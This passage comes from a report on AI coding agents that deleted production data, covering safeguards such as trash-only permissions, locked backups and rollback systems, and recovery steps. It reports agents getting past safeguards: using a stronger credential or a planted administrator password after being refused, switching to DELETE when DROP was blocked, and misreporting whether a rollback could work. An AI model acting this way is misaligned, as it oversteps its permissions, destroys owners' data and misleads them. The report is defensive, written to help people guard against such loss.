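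Railway's staff knew before the PocketOS deletion that API calls skipped the dashboard's 48-hour delay. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another customer had lost a volume and asked whether any copy existed. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

### Crane's account of the backups and Railway's

| | Crane, on 25 April | Railway, after the recovery |
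|---|---|---|
| Where the backups were | In the same volume as the data | Railway also kept separate disaster backups off-site |
| What the call did to them | Deleted them with the volume | A cascading delete made them look unavailable |
| What PocketOS could recover | A backup three months old | All its data |

Crane based his view on a warning in Railway's documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Railway didn't state there where it stores the backups. Even before the recovery, The Daily WTF doubted that they were literally in the volume, and the recovery shows that at least one current copy was somewhere else.

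Railway's account is incomplete too, because Abdelwahab mentions both the volume's own backups and the disaster backups but doesn't say which Railway used. Railway could have made the volume's backups visible again, much as AWS did for Grigorev, if the deletion had only hidden them. But if the cascading delete had destroyed them, PocketOS would have had a three-month gap in its data without the disaster backups. The difference matters to other customers because Railway makes disaster backups for everyone but volume backups only for those who set them up.

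Crane was wrong that the data was gone, but he could not see or restore any backups, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

According to Good Morning America (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. That report places the recovery on Sunday, while the message from Crane that Tom's Hardware reproduces is dated Monday, 27 April. Either way, PocketOS went without its current data for about two days in total.

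By then, Crane had attracted a lot of public attention. It isn't known whether the customer who lost a volume on 13 April got it back, or whether a disaster backup of it existed.

### What Railway changed, and what it didn't

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API calls and began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups too. A Railway employee confirmed the change in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, replying to a customer who had asked after reading Crane's post.

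The change was still in force in August 2026, when it confused a customer. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's API and command line both showed the deletion as successful, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer tried five times before learning that Railway was keeping the volume for 48 hours. An agent could also misread the result and look for another way to delete the volume, so a clearer message such as "retained for 48 hours" would help agents too.

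The delay doesn't cover every way to lose a volume's data. Wiping a volume empties it but doesn't delete it. In May 2026 a customer accidentally replaced a production volume and asked for help in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*. Railway answered that it emails a restoration link after a deletion, which works for 48 hours, but that wiped volumes are handled differently. A later Railway guide repeats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that wipes a volume instead of deleting it therefore appears to bypass Railway's added protection.

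According to the same guide, volume backups protect against "data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself". To protect against deletion of the volume, Railway recommends a logical dump, an export of the database's contents that the customer can store elsewhere. Customers can choose daily, weekly and monthly volume backups, which Railway keeps for six days, one month and three months respectively. Railway can restore a volume backup only to the project and environment it came from, so a customer can't use one to rebuild the database in a new project.

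Railway has also added point-in-time recovery, which keeps its copies in a separate storage bucket. This is an improvement on copies that belong to the volume, but Railway says that turning the feature off deletes the bucket. An agent told to cut costs might turn it off, see no change in the running database, and leave the owner unable to restore earlier data.

Customers can't count on disaster backups to fill these gaps. In September 2026, five months after PocketOS recovered everything, an ordinary customer who had never set up backups found the tables of a live application empty and asked whether Railway had a hidden copy. In *Volume data loss*, Railway's automated assistant found the volume intact and replied that automatic snapshots weren't available. An automated reply may not be the company's final answer. The case also differs from a volume deletion, because something had emptied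 the tables inside the database.

A provider can also lose its own access to a customer's copies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The deletion reached the fund's copies in more than one Google region, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway's service offline. During such an outage, Railway customers would have to wait unless they had an export stored elsewhere, which they could use to start again on another service.

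### A test that deletes a whole database

An owner can run a trial deletion to confirm that the settings above work as expected. The trial needs its own cloud account, or at least its own project and token, with no connection to production.

1. Create the smallest database the provider offers, using the same tool and the same backup settings as the real one. With Terraform, use a new folder with its own state file. Add a table with a few rows.
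2. Wait for the first automatic backup, and make a manual one too. If the real database has exports in separate storage, set up one of those as well.
3. With Terraform, run `terraform plan -destroy` and check that the list contains only the test database.
4. Delete the database by the route an agent would take, through the command line, the API or Terraform, with the same options as the real configuration.
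5. Look for each backup, and restore every one that is still there. Check that the rows have come back, and write down how long the restore took.
6. Remove whatever is left, so that it doesn't go on costing money.

The test costs as much as a few hours of the provider's cheapest server. Grigorev would have learned from it that his nightly backups would be deleted with the database, and Crane that his would be too, as far as any customer could see. The test can't reveal a provider's hidden copies, but nobody should plan around those. If only the export in separate storage survives, the owner stands to lose any data added or changed since the last export.

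## Limiting an agent to deletions that can be reversed

A trial deletion tests only one call, and telling the agent to use only the trash is a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the software had lost the instruction when it condensed a long session, as happened to Yue. Restrictions that the agent can't change are more dependable, although they have gaps too.

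### Permissions that allow only the trash

The simplest restriction is a token that the service won't accept for permanent deletion. With Gmail's `gmail.modify` scope, an agent can trash a message, but Google rejects a call to delete it permanently. Veryfront, whose software connects agents to Gmail, requests this scope and offers no tool for permanently deleting messages.

Drive, OneDrive and Outlook accept the same scopes for both kinds of deletion. For these services, the owner can give the agent a tool that makes only the trash call. In Python, the core of such a tool for Drive is two lines:

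```python
def trash_file(file_id):
    drive.files().update(fileId=file_id, body={"trashed": True}).execute()
```

The agent supplies the file's identifier, and the tool supplies the token. If the agent can also read the token, it can call `files.delete` directly. An agent that runs commands under the owner's user account can usually read any file the owner can, so the tool should run under another user account or on another machine.

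A database can enforce the same limit itself. If the `customers` table has a `deleted_at` column, an administrator can create a new login for the agent and grant it only this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers TO agent;
```

The agent can then read the table and mark customers as deleted, but PostgreSQL rejects `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` and `DROP`. The agent could still mark every customer by mistake. That would also overwrite the deletion dates of customers who were already marked, and the administrator would need a backup to tell which customers were marked by mistake.

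Database makers recommend looser permissions for applications. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested these permissions in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* by giving four small AI models 12 tasks, such as freeing disk space, with a made-up shop's data. For most of the databases, the study included 432 trials with the default login, which often had full control, and 432 with the recommended permissions.

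On PostgreSQL, agents permanently lost original shop records in 21 trials with each login. The recommended permissions block `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` but allow `DELETE`. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task, agents used `DELETE` to remove rows from a table after PostgreSQL blocked them from emptying or dropping it. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the recommended permissions reduced the number of trials with such losses from 48 to zero.

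Kaya and colleagues added this count after seeing their first results. Their planned measure also covered a backup table stored next to the live data. By that measure, the number of PostgreSQL trials with losses fell from 59 to 22, mainly because agents could no longer drop the backup table. The models tested were far weaker than the leading ones, so the rates may not apply to those, but a stronger model with the same login could run the same `DELETE`.

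Limited permissions don't help if an agent finds a stronger credential, as one did at PocketOS. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with limited permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. One model saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Before an agent starts work, the owner should therefore look for other tokens and passwords in the files and tables it can read.

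### What a "destructive" label does

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as `delete_file`, which the agent's own software, the client, can call. The server can label each tool, and one label, `destructiveHint`, distinguishes tools that may destroy something from tools that only add. If the label is missing, the client should assume the tool is destructive.

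A client can use the label to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. However, the label is only part of the tool's description and doesn't block any call. If the user has turned off confirmations, a tool labelled destructive runs like any other. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that the labels "aren't enforcement" and that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It also reports that many servers don't use the labels, and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious default.

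The label is also too coarse to separate trashing from purging. It has only two values, so it can't show how long the data stays restorable or who can restore it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes, from read-only to irreversible. Of the 481 tools they could compare with the servers' labels, 118 didn't match. Applying their approval rule to the labels instead of their own ratings would have let 20 tools run without approval that otherwise needed it, and required approval for 41 that otherwise didn't.

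The ratings are AI-assisted drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 judgements matched. The comparison shows that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as reversible, but it doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

### Delete tools in the official connectors

Google (2026) opened its MCP server for Workspace to developers as a public preview on 1 May. A June 2026 copy of Google's *MCP Reference* lists ten tools for the Gmail server, none of which deletes anything. Two can add labels, including the trash label, so an agent can use them to move a message to the trash but not to delete it permanently.

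An agent's scopes also affect whether it can delete data permanently. As of November 2026, Google's setup guide asks for two Gmail scopes, which allow reading mail and writing drafts but not permanently deleting messages. Google should even refuse to let an agent with only those scopes add the trash label. For Drive, the guide asks for `drive.file`, which allows permanent deletion of files that the user created or opened with the program, so protection there depends on which tools the server offers. Google's servers also ask for confirmation of sensitive calls, but the guide warns that connected clients can delete data.

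Microsoft's connectors are broader. The *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* lists a `delete_entity` tool that can delete many kinds of item, and a `do_action` tool that runs other Microsoft Graph operations, such as sending a message. `do_action` may also be able to run Graph's `permanentDelete`, which is the same kind of operation. Its address for a message begins with `/me/`, which the connector allows by default, and neither of the two blocks that Microsoft lists covers it. Microsoft doesn't say whether another rule stops the call, and each organisation can set its own rules. It's safest to assume that the call works until an administrator has tried it on a dummy message.

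A separate mail connector has a `deleteMessage` tool. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* doesn't state where a deleted message goes, but the connector uses Graph, so the tool probably makes Graph's ordinary delete call.

Third-party connectors can be more dangerous than official ones. PolicyLayer's *Critical-risk tools in Gmail MCP* lists a Gmail server with one tool that permanently deletes a message and another that deletes messages in bulk. Most clients show a connector's tools on their settings page, and a developer can get the list by calling `tools/list`. The list is worth checking again after an update, especially if the connector is still in preview.

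A restricted connector limits only the calls that go through it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That is true of an agent with no other route to Railway, but the PocketOS agent had a terminal and a token, and called the API directly.

### Deletion protection, delayed deletion and locked storage

Other safeguards work on the data itself, whichever tool the agent uses. One is deletion protection, which this command turns on for an RDS database:

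```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-db --deletion-protection
```

With this setting on, AWS would have refused to delete the DataTalks.Club database. Grigorev has since turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, but points out that a command can turn it off. An agent that reads the error message may run that command. The owner can prevent this by withholding `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, the permission to change the database's settings, but then the agent can't resize the database either. Deletion protection also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent that can log in to the database may still be able to drop every table.

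Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default. Eight minutes may be enough for an agent that spots its own mistake, but not for an owner who is away from their computer.

Some services let the caller skip the delay before permanent deletion. AWS's service for storing passwords normally waits at least seven days before destroying one, but the caller can set an option to remove the wait. Google Cloud's storage service lets a customer turn off soft delete, but objects already deleted stay restorable for their original period, so an agent can't destroy them by changing the setting.

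Locked storage prevents data from being destroyed before a set date. S3 provides this through Object Lock, which requires versioning and has two modes. In governance mode, a caller with a special permission can still destroy a locked version. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can destroy it or shorten the lock, except by closing the AWS account. An ordinary delete request still adds a delete marker, which the owner can remove.

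The lock applies to the owner as well as the agent, so someone who locks a large backup for ten years by mistake has to pay for ten years of storage and can't remove personal data from it on request. A lock of a few weeks in governance mode is a sensible start, provided the agent's token doesn't have the special permission to bypass it. The lock protects only data already in storage. If an agent empties a table and nobody notices, the next backup will be a locked copy of an empty table, so the lock on earlier backups should last longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

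### Backups that the agent cannot delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach any credential that can delete the backup. Backups are usually kept in a separate cloud account, where tokens for the production account don't work. A scheduled job in the separate account copies the production data into it. If the production account has to send the copies, its token should be able to add files but not delete or overwrite them.

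Kaya and colleagues also tested backups by running a set of typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four databases. The test used no AI model. With no backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL caused permanent loss, as did 18 of 21 on MySQL. With the minimum backup setup that each database's maker documents, no mistake caused permanent loss on any of the four. The data had not changed between the backup and the mistake, so the test shows that the procedures work but not how much recent data a real business would lose.

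They found one gap, on MySQL and MariaDB, where a restore did not remove a new administrator login that the mistake had created. Anyone restoring either database after an agent's mistake should check its list of users.

A restore test should cover the credentials as well as the data:

1. Put a dummy file next to the real backups. With the agent's own token, try to delete it, and make sure that the service refuses.
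2. Restore the latest backup to a new database, without touching the live one.
3. Count the rows in the largest tables and find the newest entry. The gap between that entry and the present is the amount of work a loss would cost.
4. Write down how long the restore took and which passwords it needed, and check that those passwords aren't stored only on the system that the backup is meant to replace.

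### Trash commands and blocked-command lists

On a personal computer, an agent can use a trash command in place of `rm`. Recent versions of macOS include one called `trash`, and many Linux desktops have `gio trash`. PowerShell has no simple equivalent, but these two lines send a file to the Recycle Bin:

```powershell
Add-Type -AssemblyName Microsoft.VisualBasic
[Microsoft.VisualBasic.FileIO.FileSystem]::DeleteFile('C:\work\old.txt', 'OnlyErrorDialogs', 'SendToRecycleBin')
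```

Some people redefine `rm` to run the trash command. This usually works only in an interactive terminal, so scripts and many agents still get the real `rm`. Installing a replacement program named `rm` catches more deletions, but not those made by scripts that call `/bin/rm` by its full path or use Python's `os.remove`.

Blocked-command lists have the same weakness. Most coding agents come with rules that stop certain commands or ask the user first, and some have more than a hundred such rules. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked a command's wording rather than its effect. A list that blocks `rm` must also block `unlink`, `find -delete`, `os.remove` and many others. In 77 reports, some of which are also among the 52, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to terminal commands.

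Strict lists also interfere with ordinary work, and people turn them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Kaya and colleagues compared a blocked-command list with the recommended permissions on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. The table shows how many harmful cases each would have prevented.

| Mistake | Cases | Prevented by permissions | Prevented by the list |
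|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Running a test clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Using a command written to get past the list | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The list did well partly because the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes it was tested on, in the same week. Neither safeguard stopped a valid clean-up command aimed at the wrong data, which is the cause of many losses in this field. Using both safeguards works better than using either alone, but backups are still needed.

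A rule can instead describe the effect it is meant to prevent. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives such a rule for a model that checks an agent's actions. The rule covers anything that permanently deletes files, records or stored objects "instead of moving them to a recoverable trash", and explicitly allows trash commands and Gmail's trash call. It applies even to commands its writer never thought of, but the model has to recognise what each command does.

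### Systems that let an agent undo its work

Researchers have also built systems that make deletions reversible whatever command the agent uses. Zhong and colleagues made YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk on Linux. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. The agent can't accept its own changes. At the end, the user reviews them all and accepts or discards them.

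In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so the agent left it, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and asked the user fewer questions. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small, and a user who accepts a long list of changes without reading it can still lose files.

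*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar idea for single commands. The system takes a snapshot of an isolated copy of the work environment, runs the command there, and shows the approver what the command did. If the approver refuses, the system restores the snapshot. Network access stays off because a rollback can't reverse anything that has left the environment. The approach therefore suits local files but not a delete call to Gmail or AWS.

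The conditions that trigger a rollback matter as much as the ability to roll back. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before a risky command but restores it only if the command ends with an error. If a command deletes the wrong folder without an error, the system discards the snapshot.

Another approach is to block any action that has no known reversal. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) listed by hand which actions reverse which in three simulated customer service settings. Their system then blocked any call for which it couldn't find a good enough reversal. They tested six models, with 150 attempts for each model in each setting. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored highest without the system,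 did worse with it in all three settings. The scores measure whether the agent did the job, not how much harm the system prevented, but they suggest that blocking all irreversible actions can keep a capable agent from doing useful work.

Undoing a change can also destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi restored files after an agent's edit and found that restoring the whole old file erased whatever a colleague had written since. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit avoided this, and merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. An agent should have to check for later changes before undoing an edit.

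### Whether APIs should soft-delete by default

The PocketOS loss started an argument about what a delete call should do. Crane complained that Railway's API had deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. A commenter on Hacker News replied, "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" The Daily WTF was also sceptical, arguing that most cloud providers treat valid credentials as proof of intent and that customers should protect themselves with narrow, well-guarded tokens. But it noted that Railway's narrowest token could still do anything within one environment, so a customer who wanted to change a web address in production had to use a token that could also delete production volumes.

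Another commenter described building APIs with a confirmation step. The first call deletes nothing and returns a list of what would be deleted, along with a one-time code. A second call with the code deletes the items, but the code stops working if anything on the list changes. Others objected that an agent would simply send the second call. They are probably right about an agent determined to delete something. But the PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, and a list that included the production database might have corrected the guess.

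On Hacker News, a user named jeremyccrane, apparently Crane, answered a comment about cooling-off periods with "This should be the solution." He added that all destructive actions should require a human, and someone replied that nobody could then automate any deletion. Soft delete avoids this dispute because it doesn't ask the caller to confirm anything. Railway made a narrower change than the one he proposed, delaying the deletion but leaving the call automatic.

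The better objection to soft delete is that automated systems rely on deletions taking effect immediately. Abdelwahab describes the old arrangement as a contract with customers' build and deployment scripts, under which the API carries out a valid call when a script sends one. A script may delete a test database and create another with the same name a second later. The creation fails if the deleted database still has that name. A service can avoid this problem by freeing the name at once.

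The database tests by Kaya and colleagues offer some evidence for safe defaults. Cassandra, a database for very large collections of data, automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. With the default settings, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and the snapshots could restore all of them. Nobody had to set anything up in advance, which matters because the owners who most need a backup often never made one. But Kaya and colleagues ran the recovery within seconds, and the snapshots don't cover ordinary changes to rows.

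Some deletions have to be permanent. Trashed items can take up space that live data needs, as with Salesforce's bin and Drive's item limit, so companies have a reason to purge them. Privacy law is another reason, since European law generally gives a company a month to act on a person's request to erase their data. A delay of 48 hours or a week fits within that month, but SharePoint's 93 days doesn't. One commenter on Hacker News complained that companies had for years only hidden data he wanted deleted.

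Leaked data is the most urgent case for permanent deletion, because a confidential file deleted from the wrong folder stays exposed to anyone who can open the recycle bin. *Microsoft Purview* (2026), a Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry, says Microsoft plans to let compliance administrators permanently delete selected OneDrive and SharePoint files from January 2027, skipping the recycle bins. It warns that a misconfigured policy could expose Microsoft to serious legal consequences. A service can offer permanent deletion and still keep soft delete as the default if permanent deletion requires a permission that ordinary tokens, including an agent's, don't have.

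Critics also mention the cost of keeping deleted data. If a company deletes 100 GB a day and the service keeps it for seven days, the service holds 7 × 100 = 700 GB of deleted data at any time after the first week. AWS's list price for standard S3 storage in Virginia was $0.023 per GB a month in 2025, so storing this data would cost 700 × $0.023 = $16.10 a month. On AWS's general-purpose disk volumes, at $0.08 per GB a month, it would cost $56. Either cost is small compared with the disruption of being offline for 24 hours, as DataTalks.Club was, or working without current data for two days, as PocketOS did.

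The cost is much harder to justify for temporary files, which nobody wants back. If a system writes 10 TB a day and deletes each file after an hour, it holds about 417 GB at any moment, which costs about $10 a month at the S3 price. Keeping the deleted files for seven days adds 70 TB, or about $1,600 a month. A company can keep such files in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off, and give the agent that cleans it a token that works only on that bucket.

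## Recovering data after an agent has deleted it

When a deletion gets past these safeguards, some of the surviving copies may have only hours left, and the agent may still be working. The owner should act in this order:

1. Stop the agent on the machine where it runs, then revoke its token on the service's website.
2. Save the session record, which lists the commands the agent ran, and the service's audit log.
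3. Find the exact call that deleted the data.
4. List every copy that may survive, with the time when it expires.
5. Restore the copies, starting with the one that expires first.
6. Check the restored data before anyone relies on it.

The first step is to stop the agent, because an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it, as Abdelwahab observes. Revoking the agent's token cuts it off, along with any other session or scheduled job that uses the token. A live application that uses the same token will need a new one. Revoking the token doesn't reverse settings the agent has already changed, so an S3 lifecycle rule, for example, will keep deleting objects until someone removes it.

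The agent can still help with the recovery, but it shouldn't run the commands. Grigorev has since taken away Claude's permission to execute anything. He now has it write a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself.

Many coding agents keep the session record on the computer they work on. If the lost files were on that computer's disk, the record should be copied to a USB stick, because saving a copy to the same disk could overwrite the lost files.

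The agent's own summary is the quickest way to learn what happened, but it can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, ruled out a rollback that later worked. The service's log is better evidence. AWS CloudTrail keeps a 90-day history of calls that change an account's resources, including the options in each call, so the account's owner can check whether a request to delete a database skipped the final snapshot.

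People also make mistakes under pressure. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) asked Railway to restore a Postgres database, then later explained that the vital data was in a SQLite file on a storage volume. Support staff need the identifier of the deleted item, the time of the deletion with its time zone, and a list of anything created since.

### Why deleted files sometimes survive on a disk

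A disk's index has an entry for each file, with the file's name and the location of its contents. When a command deletes a file, the operating system removes its entry or marks it as unused, and counts the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until the computer overwrites them.

Recovery programs look for leftover index entries. If they find none, they can search the whole disk for the byte patterns that mark the start of common file types such as photos and PDFs. This method usually loses the files' names and folders.

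Any use of the computer can overwrite the free space that holds the deleted files' data, so the owner should stop using the drive at once. If a program still has one of the deleted documents open, the owner can first save it to a USB stick. The safest way to search the drive is to connect it to another computer, because installing a recovery program writes to the drive.

Microsoft offers a free program called Windows File Recovery, which saves what it finds to a different drive. This command looks for a project folder on D: and saves the results to E:

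```
winfr D: E: /regular /n \project\
```

To keep the results manageable, the program skips many file types by default, including `.js`, `.json`, `.css` and `.ts`. Someone who has lost a programming project therefore needs the `/e` switch, which turns off this filter and works in NTFS and segment modes.

Recovery is much less likely to work on a solid-state drive (SSD), which most recent computers have. An SSD must erase a whole block of memory before reusing any part of it. To let the drive do this in advance, the operating system sends it a TRIM command after a deletion, listing the freed space. Afonin (2025), in *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics*, explains that most SSDs then immediately return zeros for that space, even if they haven't yet erased it. A specialist can sometimes read the memory directly, but Afonin considers this rarely worth the effort for a file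 that someone simply deleted.

In *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention*, King and Vidas (2011) deleted a large file and a small one from 15 SSDs. Under Windows XP, which doesn't use TRIM, they recovered nearly all of both files from almost every drive. Under Windows 7, they recovered none of the large file from the six drives that supported TRIM, and at most a little over a quarter of the small one.

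Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac (2019), in *Solid State Drive Forensics*, tested 12 new drives, half with TRIM turned off. They recovered far less from the drives with TRIM on. Leaving a drive idle for eight hours made no difference, but writing more files to it reduced what they could recover, even with TRIM off.

On Windows, `fsutil behavior query DisableDeleteNotify` returns zero if TRIM is on. TRIM often doesn't reach drives connected by USB, and some Linux systems send TRIM commands in batches, so shutting down quickly may save the files.

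Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah (2026), in *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs*, recovered 81 of 88 files intact with one program and 46 with another. TRIM was off on their external drive, so fewer files would probably be recoverable from a laptop's internal drive. Some of the archives they recovered wouldn't open, so checking a recovery requires opening the files as well as counting them.

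### What Google and Microsoft can restore

For online services, the time left depends on who does the restoring. These are the standard periods for work accounts:

| What the agent deleted | The user | An administrator | The provider's support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Gmail message | 30 days, from the trash | 25 more days | Nothing after that |
| A Drive file | 30 days, from the trash | 25 more days | Nothing after that |
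| A whole Google account | Nothing | 20 days | No published period |
| A SharePoint or OneDrive file | Up to 93 days, from the first recycle bin | The rest of the same 93 days, from the second bin | 14 more days, for whole site collections only |
| A SharePoint site collection | Nothing | 93 days | 14 more days |
| An Outlook message | 14 days after it leaves Deleted Items | The same 14 days, including messages in Purges, or longer under a hold | No published period |

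Microsoft counts the 93 days from the original deletion. If an agent deletes a SharePoint file on 1 June and empties the first bin on 20 June, an administrator has until 2 September to restore the file from the second bin. Microsoft's support staff can then restore the whole site collection until 16 September.

To restore a Drive file, a Google administrator has to choose a date range that includes the day the file left the trash. If a file went into the trash on 1 June and expired on 1 July, the range must include 1 July. Google runs only one Drive restoration at a time, and starting a second one stops one of them. A restoration also stops when the account reaches its storage limit. This is a risk if the owner had asked the agent to free up space, so it's best to buy more storage first.

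An administrator can't pause or stop a Gmail restoration once it has begun. Google advises companies with Vault to put the mailbox on hold, which prevents more messages from expiring while they wait.

If an agent deleted a SharePoint document and then the library that contained it, the administrator has to restore the library before the document. A deleted folder doesn't have to be restored first, because restoring a document recreates its folder. The recreated folder contains only that document, so its reappearance doesn't mean that the rest of its contents are back. Restoring a document also restores its earlier versions.

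If an agent has changed or deleted hundreds of files, Files Restore can return a whole OneDrive or SharePoint library to an earlier state. It relies on version history, and Microsoft warns that keeping fewer versions makes it less effective.

### Copies that only the provider can see

A customer's console lists only the copies that the provider's records still link to the account. A deletion can remove that link long before anything overwrites the storage, as on a disk. Providers may also have disaster backups that customers never see. That is how AWS and Railway could return data that Grigorev and Crane couldn't find.

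Contacting support immediately is therefore worthwhile, but users can't rely on it to recover the data. When an application bug deleted records from a customer's database, Railway replied that "we do not offer data recovery for user-initiated actions", according to obmakesomething in *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, Railway told a customer that it keeps no snapshots of a deleted project after the 48-hour recovery period. Google says that, for privacy reasons, it also keeps no deleted mail after the administrator's 25-day recovery period.

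Support staff may also be unsure what their own service does. In June 2026 Railway told whoszsubham that deletions made through the command line or API were immediate and permanent, although Abdelwahab had announced in April that all deletions now had a 48-hour delay. The change may not have covered whole projects, or the reply may have described the old rule. Railway's storage team agreed to look for the data, but the thread closed with no result posted.

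### A timeline with three copies

Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 1 June, a club's agent clears out what it takes to be an old test system. It deletes a mail folder of applications, a spreadsheet of members that the treasurer exported on 1 May, and the storage volume that holds the membership database.

| Copy | What it contains | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| The volume, which the hosting company keeps for 48 hours | Every member, up to the deletion | Wednesday 3 June, 10:00 |
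| The applications, which Outlook keeps for 14 days | Each member's details on joining, without later changes | Monday 15 June |
| The spreadsheet, which Dropbox keeps for 30 days | The members on 1 May | Wednesday 1 July |

If the treasurer notices the deletion at 20:00 on Tuesday, the volume can be restored for another 14 hours. The spreadsheet is the easiest copy to restore, but it stays recoverable for four weeks. The volume therefore has to be restored first, and it is also the only complete copy.

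The only step worth taking before that is to ask the administrator to put the mailbox on hold. The request takes a few minutes, and the hold keeps the applications from expiring on 15 June.

The treasurer should also make sure that the hosting company has cancelled the deletion. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer attached a deleted volume to a service, but this didn't restore it. Its status was "Ready", but the customer couldn't open the files, and the listing still showed when Railway would delete the volume.

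If the treasurer first notices the deletion on Thursday 4 June, the volume has expired. The spreadsheet lists the members as of 1 May, and the applications cover those who joined later, but changes of address since 1 May are lost. Without a hold, only the spreadsheet is left by 20 June, and the treasurer would have to look for newer members in the club's bank statements.

### Rebuilding from outside records

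Payment logs, calendars and sent emails often survive because other companies store them. Crane used them to rebuild PocketOS's bookings before Railway recovered the database. But these records were made for other purposes. A payment log shows who paid and how much, but not necessarily which car the customer booked. A confirmation email shows the booking as it was when the email went out, not changes the customer later made by phone.

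Matching these records causes further errors, even when nothing is missing. *Appointment-to-Payment Matching Challenges*, a post on the payment company Square's developer site, describes a business where some clients have two profiles, one for the booking and one for the payment. Some clients pay weeks before the appointment, and staff sometimes add a booking to the calendar afterwards. A program that matches payments to bookings by name and time can therefore pair the wrong ones or count a client twice.

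Some data leaves little trace elsewhere. obmakesomething tried to rebuild a ledger of customers' credits from purchase records and got back one row.

Anyone rebuilding a database should add a column that records where each row came from, so that staff can find and correct the doubtful ones. They should also turn off automatic billing and emails until they have checked the rows, or the system may charge customers twice. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile PocketOS's billing with its restored accounts.

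The rebuilt records can also conflict with the originals if those are later recovered. If PocketOS numbered its bookings in sequence, a booking made while it was running on the old backup could have the same number as an earlier one in the recovered database. Copying the new bookings across without renumbering them would then overwrite old ones or attach payments to the wrong customer.

### Checks after a restore

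The safest approach is to restore a database beside the damaged one, as with point-in-time recovery, and to keep both until the checks are done. obmakesomething also copied the database file before and after each recovery attempt, so a failed attempt couldn't make the loss worse.

For a shop's database, these queries count the orders, find the newest one, and count the orders whose customer is missing:

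```sql
SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders;

SELECT count(*)
FROM orders o LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id IS NOT NULL AND c.id IS NULL;
```

A row count is useful only when compared with an earlier figure, such as one from last month's report. Grigorev's row count was reassuring, but it didn't prove that he had all his data back, because he had no count from just before the deletion. The date of the newest order shows where the restored data stops. The second query should return zero. If it doesn't, someone has probably restored the orders from a later copy than the customers, or left some customers out.

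After files are restored, their owner should open several from different folders and ask a colleague to open them too, because a file restored by a Drive administrator is no longer shared with anyone. Restoring from an older backup can instead bring back access for people who have since left the company.

The last step is to delete the temporary copies. Grigorev had created an empty database while he waited for AWS, and once the real one was running again, he had to delete the empty one without deleting the real one by mistake.

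## What is known about the losses and about users' expectations

In four of nine cases with a reasonably detailed public account, the owner got the data back. The last column is based mainly on the owners' own reports.

| Case | Path taken | Copy skipped or destroyed | What survived | Lost for good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
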